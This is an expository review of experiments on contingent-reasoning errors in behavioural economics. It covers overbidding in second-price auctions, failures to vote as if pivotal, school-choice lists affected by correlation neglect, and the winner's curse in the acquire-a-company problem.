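# Errors in contingent reasoning in laboratory games, and which mechanisms people can play well

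## What contingent reasoning is and how an error in it is detected

Contingent reasoning means working out what each available choice would lead to in each possible case, before knowing which case holds. A voter reasons this way when she asks what her vote would do if the others split evenly. A bidder does it when she asks what her bid would do if the strongest rival offered $8, or $12. A contingency is any such set of possible circumstances, made up of chance events and other players' moves. Standard game theory assumes that people can reason this way. Laboratory experiments suggest that many people do not, at least until prompted. An early and often repeated demonstration comes from auctions.

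### Two auctions that should give the same result

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder secretly submits one bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, a version of the English auction, the price rises step by step, and bidders decide when to leave and cannot return. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival left.

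William Vickrey pointed out in 1961 that the clock auction and the second-price sealed-bid auction are equivalent. As Li (2024) retells the argument in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, a bidder in the clock auction in effect picks a price at which to quit. The highest quitting price wins and the winner pays the second-highest, so a quitting price is a bid. The argument depends on each bidder knowing what the object is worth to her. If its value is uncertain and partly common to everyone, a bidder can learn about it by watching others drop out, and the equivalence fails with more than two bidders, as *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction* in the online teaching handbook EconPort notes.

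Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, tested the equivalence. They auctioned a virtual prize, told each participant what it was worth to her in dollars, and paid the winner that value minus the price. The experimenters therefore knew every bidder's true value, which observers of real auctions seldom know. Values were affiliated, meaning that a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. This does not change the theoretical prediction that people bid their value in the sealed-bid auction and stay in the clock auction until the price reaches that value.

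The prediction held in the clock auction after a short period of learning, but prices in the sealed-bid auction stayed too high. Li reports that participants played one format 30 times in a row, and that the price equalled the second-highest value in 76 percent of the clock auctions and in no more than 20 percent of the sealed-bid ones. According to EconPort, the experimenters wrote all the bids and the winner's profit on a blackboard after each round, so the high sealed-bid prices are hard to attribute to a lack of information.

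In a follow-up, *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) drew values at random between $0 and $28.30 and ran second-price auctions with five or ten bidders. With five bidders, 67 percent of bids exceeded the bidder's value, 27 percent were within five cents of it and about 6 percent were below it. Only two of 21 participants ended with five or more consecutive rounds of bidding exactly their value. The others had little pressure to do so, because the winner of a five-bidder auction lost money only about a quarter of the time, so a given bidder lost money in only about 5 percent of rounds.

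### Why bidding one's value is best

Suppose the object is worth $10 to a bidder and she hesitates between bidding $10 and bidding $11. What each bid earns her depends on the highest rival bid:

| Highest rival bid | She bids $10 | She bids $11 |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | buys at $8, gains $2 | buys at $8, gains $2 |
| $10.50 | does not buy, $0 | buys at $10.50, loses $0.50 |
| $12 | does not buy, $0 | does not buy, $0 |

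The higher bid changes the result only in the middle row, and there it costs her money.

To prove this in general, let *v* be her value and *m* the highest rival bid. If she wins, she pays *m* and earns *v* − *m*; otherwise she earns nothing. Her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays. She wants to win when *m* is below *v* and lose when *m* is above *v*, and a bid of exactly *v* does both. (If *m* equals *v*, winning earns her nothing, so it doesn't matter to her how the tie is broken.) Bidding above *v* adds only wins at prices above *v*, which lose her money, and bidding below *v* gives up some profitable wins. For example, if her value is $10 and she bids $9 against a rival's $9.50, she misses a gain of $0.50.

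She doesn't need to guess what her rivals will do, but she does need to compare the two bids against the same rival bid, one row at a time. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, describes a person who cannot make this comparison. Such a bidder knows which outcomes each bid might bring, but cannot reason that if $11 would win the object at $8, then $10 would also win it at $8. This bidder sees only that $11 might bring a bargain and $10 might bring nothing, and so has no reason to prefer $10.

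Li also gives a simpler example, with four outcomes that a player ranks A, B, C, D from best to worst. Playing left leads to A or C, and playing right leads to B or D, depending on a rival's unseen move. In one game, left gives A and right gives B after one rival move, while left gives C and right gives D after the other, so left is better in both cases. In a second game, left gives C and right gives B after one rival move, while left gives A and right gives D after the other, so right is better in the first case. A player who considers only that left leads to A or C and right leads to B or D cannot tell the two games apart, though only in the first game is left better whatever the rival does.

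Some pairs of bids take more work to compare than others. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, considers an auction with whole-dollar bids from $0 to $7, no sale in a tie, and a bidder who values the object at $3.50. Her best bid is $4. It gives a different payoff from a bid of $7 when the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, so she has three cases to check. It gives a different payoff from a bid of $3 only when the highest rival bid is $3, in which case bidding $4 wins and earns her $0.50. In each comparison, she can ignore the other rival bids if she notices that they don't affect the difference in payoff.

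In a passage that Li (2017) quotes, Levin and colleagues remark that it is "far from obvious" from the sealed-bid rules that a bid modestly above value adds only wins the bidder does not want. Kagel and Levin similarly note that bidders would have to ask what they gain by bidding above value and winning, compared with bidding their value, and that this question does not seem to come naturally to them. They suggest that bidders more naturally think a higher bid improves the chance of winning at little extra cost, an impression that most rounds seem to confirm.

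### Strategies, mechanisms and events that have not happened

The extensive form of a game is its full description as a sequence of moves, including who moves when, what they know and what they can do. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. For a bidder with a given value, a strategy in the sealed-bid auction is a single bid, while in the clock auction it is a choice to stay or leave at each price she may face. A mechanism, such as an auction or a school-assignment procedure, is a set of rules for a game designed to produce an outcome.

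A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if every participant has a dominant strategy, which is usually to tell the truth about what she wants. Both auctions are strategy-proof. Their extensive forms differ, but the same plans lead to the same payoffs in both, as long as bidders in the clock auction choose a quitting price and keep to it. An analysis based only on plans and payoffs therefore predicts the same behaviour in both. Li's later criterion of obvious dominance distinguishes them by whether a player can see what is best without the row-by-row comparison.

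Experiments study two kinds of events that a player has to imagine. Some have not been observed yet. For example, the highest rival bid already exists when a bidder seals her envelope, and she will learn it within minutes. Others never occur if everyone plays as the theory predicts, and game theorists describe these as off the equilibrium path. For example, a contract may require a seller to report the quality of her goods and allow the buyer to challenge a false report, in which case the seller pays a heavy fine. If both play as predicted, the seller reports honestly because of the fine, so the buyer has nothing to challenge and the fine is never charged. A seller who misjudges what would happen after a challenge may lie.

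This distinction affects learning. A bidder who plays 30 rounds will see many different rival bids and has at least some chance to correct herself, but a wrong idea about a challenge that never comes can last indefinitely because nobody gains experience of it. In both cases the player must reason about a hypothetical event as if it had happened, and there is reason to think this causes much of the difficulty. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026), a theoretical paper, brings together experiments on auctions, voting, market prices and public goods in which people choose more rationally when they observe the relevant variable before acting than when it is hypothetical.

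### Testing for the error

A bad choice alone does not show a failure of contingent reasoning. People may overbid because they cannot do the arithmetic, hold odd beliefs about their rivals, or like to win. *Cognitive Limitations*, Niederle and Vespa's (2023) review of the experimental evidence, sets out a way to tell these causes apart.

Let Ω be the set of states, each state ω being one full way in which chance and the other players' moves could turn out. A person chooses an action *a* and receives a payoff *u*(*a*, ω). If state ω has probability *p*(ω), action *a* is worth Σ *p*(ω) *u*(*a*, ω), the sum running over all the states. A contingency is any subset of Ω. To compare *a* with another action *b*, she needs the difference

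Σ *p*(ω) [*u*(*a*, ω) − *u*(*b*, ω)].

Every state in which the two actions pay the same contributes zero to the difference in expected payoff. The remaining states form the relevant contingency, and she can ignore the rest without changing the comparison. In the auction example, suppose the highest rival bid is $8 with probability 50 percent, $10.50 with probability 10 percent and $12 with probability 40 percent. The payoffs from bidding $10 and $11 differ only when the rival bid is $10.50, so bidding $10 is better by 0.1 × $0.50, or five cents, on average. A bid of $11 can still look attractive because it wins 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a bid of $10. Because truthful bidding is dominant, other probabilities could change the size of the difference but never make $11 the better bid.

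Niederle and Vespa define a failure of contingent thinking as choosing badly when a problem is presented in the ordinary way but well when the presentation directs attention to all the relevant cases. An experimenter can direct a bidder's attention by telling her that the highest rival bid is $10.50 and asking whether she wants to buy at that price. He can also leave her as uncertain as before and reword the rules, explaining that she will win with either of her two possible bids if the highest rival bid is below $10 and lose with either if it is above $11, so her choice matters only in between. Rewording is the cleaner test because it reveals nothing about what the rivals have done and gives her no practice with feedback.

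People who choose well with such help have shown that they want the money and can compute the payoffs once they look at the right case. A taste for winning, or a belief that other players act at random, would still distort their choices when they had the help. People who choose badly even with help may do so for any of these reasons or for another, so Niederle and Vespa do not count them as failing at contingent reasoning. The test therefore separates people within an experiment but seldom explains everyone's errors. When different people see the two presentations, the difference in success rates estimates the share of people who choose well only with help, assuming that the help misled nobody.

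By this standard, the 1987 experiment is suggestive but not conclusive. The clock does put bidders in the cases that matter, since at a price of $10.50 they only have to decide whether to stay in. But bidders also see how many rivals remain, they answer a yes-or-no question instead of naming a figure, and anyone who stays past her value and wins is certain to lose money. Later experiments tested these features separately. Kagel and Levin could still rule out some other explanations with the data they had. Attitudes to risk cannot explain overbidding, because bidding one's value is best whatever a bidder's attitude to risk. Joy in winning should have raised bids under the clock too. Spite from bidders with little hope of winning would raise bids mainly at low values, but participants added a roughly constant markup across the whole range. Niederle and Vespa find the same gap in many classic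 experiments on auctions and matching, which establish that people make errors but lack the treatments that would show why.

Where researchers have run such treatments, the error has taken three forms. First, people miss the relevant case. A member of a three-person committee affects the result only if the other two disagree, and their disagreement may be informative because of what they know, yet many members vote as if the others were not there. The overbidder in the sealed-bid auction, who overlooks the rival bids between her value and her bid, probably makes the same error. Second, people consider too few cases. A buyer bidding for a company of unknown worth focuses on the profit if it is valuable and forgets the loss if it is not. Third, people consider too many cases. Offered two bets that pay the same if a blue ball comes up, some people take that case into account and choose differently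 once the experimenter sets it aside. The tasks also differ in how much players must work out for themselves. People choosing between the bets are told every payoff, while the buyer has to calculate hers. The committee member has the most to work out, because nobody has told her that there is a case in which her vote is decisive. She must identify it from the voting rule and the way the other two vote.

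## Finding the case in which one's choice matters

### A vote with two computers

Niederle and Vespa use a voting problem to illustrate how people miss the relevant case. An experimenter draws one ball at random from a jar holding seven red balls and three blue ones. A committee of one person and two computers votes on the ball's colour, and the person wins a prize if the majority names the right one. She knows what the jar contains but has not seen the ball. She also knows that one computer always votes red and the other always votes for the ball's true colour.

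Red looks like the natural vote, because seven balls in ten are red. To see why it is the wrong one, she has to take the two colours in turn:

| Ball | Chance | Computers' votes | She votes red | She votes blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | red, red | majority red, prize | majority red, prize |
| Blue | 30% | red, blue | majority red, no prize | majority blue, prize |

If the ball is red, the computers form a majority without her. If it is blue, they disagree and she breaks the tie. Her vote is therefore pivotal, meaning it changes the result, only when the ball is blue. Voting blue always wins the prize, while voting red wins it 70 percent of the time. The seven red balls are irrelevant to her decision. With 99 red balls and one blue one, she should still vote blue, though her vote would matter in only one draw out of a hundred.

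The voter has to notice that her vote counts only if the computers disagree, and then work out that they disagree only when the ball is blue. After that, it is easy to see that she should vote blue. Someone who votes red may have missed either step.

### What human committees could not show

Economists studied this kind of reasoning in groups of people before they used computers. In an experiment on juries by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), each juror had a private and imperfect clue about the defendant's guilt. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict. If the others are following their own clues, their votes are then good evidence of guilt, so a juror whose own clue suggests innocence may still do best to convict. Under majority rule, her vote matters when the others are evenly split, so she should follow her clue.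 Participants voted against their clues under unanimity but not under majority rule, as if they had reasoned this way. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2008, 2010) found that uninformed voters often abstained and let better-informed voters decide, which also fits the theory.

Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, note other explanations for such votes. A juror with an "innocent" clue may vote to convict to avoid being the one person who sets the defendant free. The right vote also depends on what she expects of the other jurors, and some set of expectations will justify almost any vote. An observer who doesn't know her expectations cannot tell from her vote whether she considered when it would count. Later voting experiments by Louis (2015) and by Ali, Mihm, Siga and Tergiman (2021) added treatments that help people with the relevant cases, and Niederle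 and Vespa count both as evidence of failures of contingent thinking.

Computers with published rules remove the uncertainty about the other voters. They also let the experimenter choose rules that make the inference easy.

### Imagining a disagreement and seeing one

*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports the main experiment of this kind. Its computers differ slightly from those in the example above. Both see the ball and follow the same rule. If the ball is red, they vote red. If it is blue, each independently votes blue with a stated probability *q* and otherwise votes red. A disagreement still reveals a blue ball, so blue is still the right vote, but it no longer wins every time, because both computers may vote red when the ball is blue.

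With seven red balls, three blue ones and *q* = ½, for example, a subject who votes blue wins whenever the ball is red, and also when it is blue and at least one computer votes blue. Her chance of winning is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 92.5 percent. If she votes red, she wins when the ball is red, and also when it is blue and both computers vote blue, so her chance is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 77.5 percent. She does not need to do this arithmetic to vote correctly.

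Students at New York University played 45 rounds for $2 a round. The screen showed the mix of balls and the value of *q*, both of which changed each round. In some rounds the experimenters swapped the roles of the colours, so that a student who always voted blue would not appear to understand the game. Of the 118 students who voted without seeing the computers' votes, 60 learned nothing about their results until the end. The other 58 saw the ball, all the votes and their payoff after every round. Esponda and Vespa counted a student as voting correctly from the round after which she made no more mistakes. Only about 10 percent voted correctly from the start.

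After the 45 rounds the students wrote advice for another participant, answered two questions meant as hints, and finally read a full explanation of why the vote matters only in one case. The share voting correctly at each stage was:

| Stage | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| By round 40 | 19% | 47% |
| When writing advice | 22% | 50% |
| After both hints | 28% | 52% |
| After the explanation | 57% | 62% |

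Feedback helped a good deal, although about half the students who received it still made mistakes. The hints helped very little. The second hint asked whether the student's vote could change the majority's colour if the ball were red. Of the 76 students then voting wrongly, 62 answered correctly that it could not, but only five of them went on to vote correctly. The rest knew the fact that determines the answer but did not use it. Even the full explanation worked less well than the table suggests. Three-quarters of the students voted correctly in the round that repeated the explained example, but many of them voted wrongly when the colours were swapped.

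Another 58 students faced the same problem but saw how the computers had voted before voting themselves. They still had to work out the ball's color. For example, a student who knows that the jar holds seven red balls, and who sees one red vote and one blue vote, must infer that the ball is blue. After 45 rounds, these students gave paid advice on two cases in which the computers disagreed, and about three-quarters got both right (the working paper gives 78 percent in one passage and 72 percent in another). In a further 45 rounds of recommendations, mostly on cases in which the computers disagreed, the share who had stopped making mistakes reached about 80 percent.

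Then the experimenters asked the same students to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes. Only 21 percent gave the right advice. The students had just played 93 rounds of the version with visible votes, but they did no better than students who had never seen it.

The comparison separates two abilities that earlier experiments had not: extracting information from what others do, and imagining an event that one has not observed. Students needed the first in both versions and the second only when the votes were hidden. Since most of them drew the right conclusion when they saw a disagreement on the screen, their trouble in the hidden version must lie mainly in imagining the disagreement.

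The design also addresses several other explanations. The students knew the rules the other voters followed, so wrong beliefs about those voters cannot explain the errors. Weak incentives cannot explain them alone, because in the visible version the typical student had a decisive vote in only seven of the first 45 rounds, could see how rarely it mattered, and still voted correctly. About 90 percent of participants passed the comprehension questions when the experimenters paid for correct answers. Esponda and Vespa also tested whether the constant changes of jar and rule confused people. Their treatment, reported in the *Online Appendix* to the 2014 paper, kept seven red balls and *q* = ½ throughout, with feedback and a full record of past rounds on the screen. By round 40, 49 percent of its 59 participants were voting correctly, almost the same share as with a changing jar.

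Most of the students who went wrong voted for the more common colour in the jar, voted for the colour that the computers were more likely to choose, or mixed these two strategies. Some of them paid attention to the computers' rule, but they followed the computers' likely choice without considering what the rule implied about the rounds in which their own vote would count.

In another treatment, with 61 students, the computers knew nothing about the ball's color. The student won $2 if at least one of the three votes matched the ball. The second computer always voted red if the first had voted blue, so every round had at least one red vote, and a student could guarantee the prize by voting blue. By round 40, only 36 percent were consistently doing so. Players therefore have difficulty even when they only have to notice which combinations of votes can occur, and have nothing to learn from better-informed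 people.

### Choosing a vote for the case of disagreement

Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, ran the cleaner test, which rewords the problem but leaves the uncertainty in place. They used the simpler vote from the start of this section, with white and black balls instead of red and blue and a prize of $5. In the ordinary version, 15.2 percent of participants voted correctly. Other participants learned what they would receive if the computers agreed, then chose a vote for the case in which the computers disagreed, without knowing whether that case had occurred. In this version, 54 percent voted correctly. The study also applies the method to auctions and to choices between bets.

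The difference of about 39 percentage points estimates the share of people whose only problem was contingent reasoning. A second group of 131 participants faced both versions, so this share can be counted directly. In that group, 42 percent voted wrongly in the ordinary version and correctly in the redescribed one, 3.8 percent did the reverse, 17.6 percent were right both times, and 36.6 percent were wrong both times. All 131 saw the ordinary version first, so some of the improvement may come from having thought about the problem before.

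Under the new description, people learn that their vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they are asked to decide as if the computers had disagreed. To find out which of these helps, the experimenters gave 71 students only the first, telling them that their vote would decide the result if the computers disagreed and would not affect their payoff otherwise. Only 22.5 percent voted correctly, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 15.2 percent in the ordinary version and well below the 54 percent under the new description. These students came from a different university, but the comparison adjusts for measured differences between the samples. This result and the failure of the hints in the earlier experiment both show that people can know which case matters and still not decide as though they were in it.

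Even when asked what to do in case of disagreement, 46 percent still voted wrongly, and Niederle and Vespa conclude that people must have limitations other than difficulty with contingent reasoning. The redescribed problem still requires them to infer the colour of the ball from the disagreement, and some may not manage it. Others may think the computers vote erratically, or may want to name the more likely colour for its own sake. The gap between this 46 percent and the quarter or so who failed when they could see a disagreement does not show how much seeing it helps, because the experiments differed in other ways. Their computers followed different rules, and the second figure comes from advice that participants gave after playing 45 rounds.

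### The second college on the list

The same kind of oversight can lead a college applicant to choose badly. Suppose three colleges admit students based on one exam, and every whole-number score from 0 to 99 is equally likely. College A is worth $10 to the applicant and requires a score of at least 50. College B is worth $5 and requires at least 45. College C is worth $2.50 and admits everyone. The applicant must list two colleges before she knows her score, and she attends the first one on her list that admits her.

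Putting A first is an easy decision. The second place on the list is harder:

| Score | Chance | A, then B | A, then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 99 | 50% | $10 | $10 |
| 45 to 49 | 5% | $5 | $2.50 |
| 0 to 44 | 45% | $0 | $2.50 |
| Average | | $5.25 | $6.25 |

Her second choice matters only if A rejects her, which means her score is below 50. B will then admit her only if her score is from 45 to 49, five of the 50 scores still possible. Listing B instead of C earns her $2.50 more with those five scores and $2.50 less with the other 45. The list with B is both riskier and worse on average, so nobody who dislikes risk should choose it.

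Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2020), in *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, gave this problem to 165 students at Pennsylvania State University, who received the value of the college that admitted them. Of these students, 48.5 percent chose A then B, and 44.9 percent chose A then C. The same students also faced a version in which each college set its own exam, with independent scores, and B required a 90. In this version B admits one applicant in ten regardless of A's decision, so each list offers the same chance of each prize as before. This time 10.9 percent chose A then B, and 84.2 percent chose A then C. Across nine such pairs of problems, students chose A then B on average 20 percentage points more often when a single score decided admission at every college.

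Risk preferences cannot explain this difference, because the risks are identical. The experimenters also offered students the two sets of chances as lotteries with stated odds, and most preferred the one that corresponds to A then C. Their college lists agreed with their choice of lottery 67 percent of the time with separate exams and 44 percent with a single exam.

One of the nine pairs set B's cutoff at 55, above A's, so B was certain to reject anyone whom A rejected. Fewer students made the mistake with this pair, though it was still more common with one exam than with several. Real applicants make similar mistakes. British students commonly name a "firm" and an "insurance" choice before they have their exam results, and 42 percent of those who apply before their results name an insurance choice whose conditions are at least as strict as those of their firm choice. In Kenya, primary-school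 pupils also list secondary schools before sitting the exam. Among the top 5 percent of candidates in 2004, 36 percent listed a second-choice national school that was more selective than their first choice. Such lists are among the few clear mistakes in field data. Researchers seldom know how much an applicant values each school, so an unusual preference could usually explain a bold list.

### Overlooked case or overlooked correlation

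Rees-Jones and his co-authors attribute the error to correlation neglect, a tendency to treat related events as if they were independent. Over all scores, B admits 55 percent of applicants. Someone who assumes that the chance is still 55 percent after a rejection by A will value A then B at 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.55 × $5, or about $6.38. That is slightly more than the $6.25 from A then C, so the mistaken list looks better.

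They offer two further pieces of evidence. First, they gave the Pennsylvania students an established test of correlation neglect, in which people estimate a number from several reports that partly repeat the same information. Students who counted the repeated information as new were more likely to choose A then B with one exam and A then C with several. This evidence is fairly weak, because the analysis leaves out the 40 percent of students whose test scores fell outside the range that can be interpreted using the theory. The researchers had not planned this exclusion in advance, and the association is weaker when those students are included.

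The second piece is a further experiment with 165 online participants and randomly generated cutoffs. The chances differed between the single exam and the separate ones. An applicant who cared only about average earnings would have chosen "A then B" about 22 percentage points less often with the single exam, but participants chose it only 3 points less often. A statistical model of their choices fitted best when it assumed that they calculated every chance as if the exams were separate, even when there was only one.

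This shows convincingly which probabilities people act on, but not why they do so. An applicant may believe that the two admissions are unrelated. Or she may know that one exam decides both but never ask what will be true if A turns her down, and so use B's overall admission rate of 55 percent. She would choose the same lists in either case. Rees-Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "correlation neglect" as a name for the behaviour whatever its cause. The online experiment was open only to people who could correctly state whether one score or several would decide admission. This counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, because participants had at least registered that there was a single exam.

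Niederle and Vespa suggest ways to tell the accounts apart. An experimenter could ask applicants which scores are possible for someone whom A has rejected. An applicant who answers "below 50" and still lists B understands the connection but has not used it. The experimenter could also reword the instructions as in the committee vote, asking applicants for a first choice and then for a second that will be used only if the first college rejects them. Or the experimenter could let applicants wait for A's decision before naming a second college. People who had only overlooked the case of rejection should then switch to C, while people who believe the admissions are independent should stay with B.

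In an online experiment with 1,999 participants, Rees-Jones and colleagues tested five ways of helping applicants who faced a single exam. Most had small effects, but one modelled on an approach used by the British admissions service, UCAS, removed about half of the effect of correlation. The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. For applicants who think of the admissions as separate, Niederle and Vespa suggest stressing that there is one exam, perhaps by keeping the score in a central place where every college looks it up. Applicants who already know this need help thinking about what to do after a rejection.

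## Keeping several uncertain cases in view

In the committee vote, a voter can ignore every case but one, but in other problems a player has to work out what each choice would earn in every case and weigh the results together. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman devised the best-known example in 1985. In their exercise, which Thaler (1988) reprints, the reader represents a company considering a takeover of another.

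### Buying a company of unknown value

In the simplest form of the problem, a firm is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability. The buyer would run it better, so it is worth 1.5 times as much to her. She makes one offer without knowing the value. The owner knows the value and sells if the offer is at least that high.

Only offers of 20 and 120 make sense. An offer of 70, for example, buys the firm only when it is worth 20, and an offer of 20 would do the same for 50 less. Offers below 20 buy nothing, and offers above 120 pay more than necessary.

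| Offer | Firm worth 20 | Firm worth 120 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | no sale, 0 | +5 |
| 120 | 30 − 120 = −90 | 180 − 120 = 60 | −15 |

The buyer should offer 20 unless she likes risk a great deal. More generally, if the two possible values are *L* and *H*, offering *L* earns her *L*/4 on average, and offering *H* earns her 3*L*/4 − *H*/4. The low offer therefore earns more on average whenever *H* is more than twice *L*.

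In the original version, the firm's value could be any whole number from 0 to 100. An offer of 60 then succeeds only if the firm is worth 60 or less. Such firms are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses 15 on average. Any other positive offer up to 100 also loses money on average, so the best offer is zero. Most people offer between 50 and 75. Charness and Levin (2009) report in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* that when researchers asked for reasons, a typical answer was that the firm is worth 50 on average, and therefore 75 to the buyer, so an offer of 65 leaves both sides with a good profit. This answer overlooks that the owner will keep any firm worth more than 65. The mistake is a form of the winner's curse, in which a bidder wins an auction but loses money by ignoring what winning reveals about the item's value. Three petroleum engineers first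 described the curse in 1971, to explain why oil companies had earned so little from offshore leases.

### Taking away the seller

A buyer who offers too much may have forgotten one of the possible values or misjudged how the owner decides. Charness and Levin removed the owner. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw 100 numbered cards on a screen, which the computer then shuffled and turned face down. Each student named a bid and picked a card. If her bid was at least as high as the number on the card, she paid the bid and received 1.5 times the number. Otherwise she neither paid nor received anything.

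With cards numbered 0 to 99, the best bid is still zero. Students bid zero in 8 to 40 percent of rounds, depending on the order of the tasks and the detail in the instructions. When half the cards showed 0 and half showed 99, they bid zero in 30 to 59 percent of rounds. Some students may have avoided bidding zero only because it is dull, so Charness and Levin gave others cards worth 20 or 119. A bid of 20 then earns a profit half the time. These students bid 20 in 49 percent of rounds after short instructions and in 58 percent after longer ones. They saw the result of every round, but their bids improved little over 30 rounds.

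The cards have no owner, so wrong beliefs about another player cannot explain these bids, and formal models that attribute the winner's curse to such beliefs do not apply as written. Bidders in real auctions may also have wrong beliefs about their rivals, but people can evidently overpay without such beliefs.

When the cards were worth 0 or 99 and the instructions were detailed, 91 percent of bids were 0, 99 or 100, so most students saw that intermediate bids were pointless. Many then bid 99, although 0 was the better bid. Understanding only part of the problem could therefore increase their losses. Someone who bids 99 on the two-value cards loses about 25 on average, while someone who bids 68 on the full range of cards loses about 12.

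To test whether a taste for risk explained the high bids, Charness and Levin offered 86 other students the same choice as four bets with every gain and loss stated. The bet equivalent to a bid of 99, for example, gave an even chance of gaining $4.95 or losing $9.90. About 80 percent chose the bet that corresponded to the best bid, so a taste for risk can explain only a minority of the high bids. But because these students did not have to do any of the work of turning a bid into gains and losses, the comparison does not show which part of that work is hard.

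### One uncertain firm or two known ones

A buyer facing a firm of unknown value must consider two possible values instead of one, and she does not know which is real. *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019) separates these two difficulties using three versions of the problem.

In the one-value version, the buyer knows what the firm is worth and should offer exactly that. In the deterministic version, two firms are for sale, one worth 20 and the other worth 120. The buyer names a single price, which goes to both. If she offers 20 she buys the cheaper firm, and if she offers 120 she buys both and pays 120 for each. The probabilistic version is the original problem, with one firm that is worth 20 or 120 with equal chance. The experimenters doubled the profits in the probabilistic version so that each offer earned the same on average as in the deterministic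 one:

| Offer | Probabilistic: one uncertain firm | Deterministic: two known firms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +20 or 0 | +10 |
| 120 | −180 or +120 | −30 |

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The uncertain firm was shown to 188 of them and the two known firms to 183. They could offer any whole number from 0 to 150 and received no feedback. In the first 20 rounds, the higher value was always more than twice the lower one, so the low offer was best. In the next five rounds, the values were close together and the high offer was best. With values of 50 and 54, for example, an offer of 50 for the uncertain firm earns 50 or nothing, while an offer of 54 earns either 42 or 54, so anyone who prefers more money to less should offer 54. These five rounds also helped identify people who followed a fixed rule, such as always offering the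 lower number.

Martínez-Marquina and colleagues classed a participant as maximising if she made the best offer in the last five of the 20 rounds and in all five later rounds. Another 428 people played the one-value version for 25 rounds, and the researchers classed them as maximising if they offered exactly the firm's value in each of the last ten.

| Version | Values to consider | Uncertainty | Share maximising |
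|---|---|---|---|
| One-value | one | no | 62.6% |
| Deterministic | two | no | 41.5% |
| Probabilistic | two | yes | 19.7% |

A second firm lowers the success rate by about 21 percentage points, a loss that Martínez-Marquina and colleagues attribute to "computational complexity". Uncertainty about which value is real lowers it by another 22 points, which they call the loss of the "power of certainty". Uncertainty accounts for about half of the total 43-point drop.

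The estimate of one half depends on the measure. The *Online Appendices for "Failures in Contingent Reasoning"* report that the share due to uncertainty is between 54 and 56 percent under looser definitions of maximising, which allow an occasional wrong offer or one that is a point or two too high. The share is about 70 percent when measured by the profit that the median participant lost. The 428 people who had practised with one firm of known value then played one of the two harder versions, which provided a replication. In it, 27.8 percent maximised with the uncertain firm and 47.2 percent with two known firms. Among those who had mastered the one-firm problem, uncertainty accounted for 40 percent of the drop.

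The effect also looks smaller when measured by single offers than by the number of people who were consistently right. Over the first 20 rounds, 43 percent of offers for the uncertain firm equalled the lower value, compared with 54 percent of offers for the two known firms. That 11-point difference is still larger than the improvement people seem to get from experience. Charness and Levin's students, who had feedback, made the low bid in 51 percent of their first ten rounds with cards worth 20 or 119, and in 56 percent of the next ten.

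### People who refused the gamble

Someone who offers 120 for the uncertain firm may understand the odds and enjoy the risk. With two known firms, the same offer is certain to lose money, so a taste for risk could produce a gap between the versions without any error in reasoning. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues therefore asked participants to make three choices between bets that matched the low and high offers. In one, the safer bet gave an even chance of 0 or 20, and the riskier bet gave an even chance of losing 180 or winning 120. About 70 percent of participants refused the riskier bet all three times, and adjusting for these answers left the gap almost unchanged. The gap also appeared in the five later rounds, where the high offer is best whatever a person's attitude to risk. In those rounds, 65 percent of participants with two known firms were right every time, compared with 48 percent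 of those with the uncertain firm.

People who refused all three risky bets still offered the higher value in 19 percent of the first 20 rounds with the uncertain firm. With two known firms, where the high offer was certain to lose money, people who had refused the bets made that offer 16 percent of the time. Many high offers in both versions are therefore plain mistakes.

### What participants told the next person

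After the 25 rounds, participants wrote advice for someone about to face the problem with values of 20 and 120. That person would read advice from five participants and choose the most helpful, and whoever wrote it would earn the same amount as the reader. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues checked whether the advice mentioned all four relevant outcomes, meaning the result of each sensible offer at each value.

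Among people who wrote advice, 52.5 percent of those with two known firms mentioned all four outcomes, compared with 26.6 percent of those with the uncertain firm. Only three of the 188 people with the uncertain firm worked out the profits from both offers. People who mentioned all four outcomes had more often chosen well. With the uncertain firm, 52 percent of them had maximised, compared with 8 percent of everyone else. With two known firms, the figures were 65 and 16 percent. Adjusting for whether the advice mentioned all four outcomes reduced the gap between the versions by more than half, and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

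Some of the incomplete advice shows which case a person had in mind. About 13 percent of people who faced the uncertain firm stressed the large gain from buying a firm worth 120 and left out the loss from paying that much for a low-value one. Most of them had offered the higher value at least some of the time when the low offer was best, yet most also turned down the equivalent bet when it was written out. Another 13 percent mentioned only the large loss. They tended to offer the lower value, and some kept doing so after the values changed and the high offer became best.

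Niederle and Vespa suggest why certainty might help. A buyer can work out that an offer of 120 earns 60 on a valuable firm without thinking about a less valuable one. If both firms are for sale, the offer has a single result, which she can calculate only by considering both. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues add that people may feel they have some control over chance, as if a high offer made a valuable firm more likely. They propose telling buyers that the computer has already picked the firm, which should reduce errors if this feeling is part of the cause.

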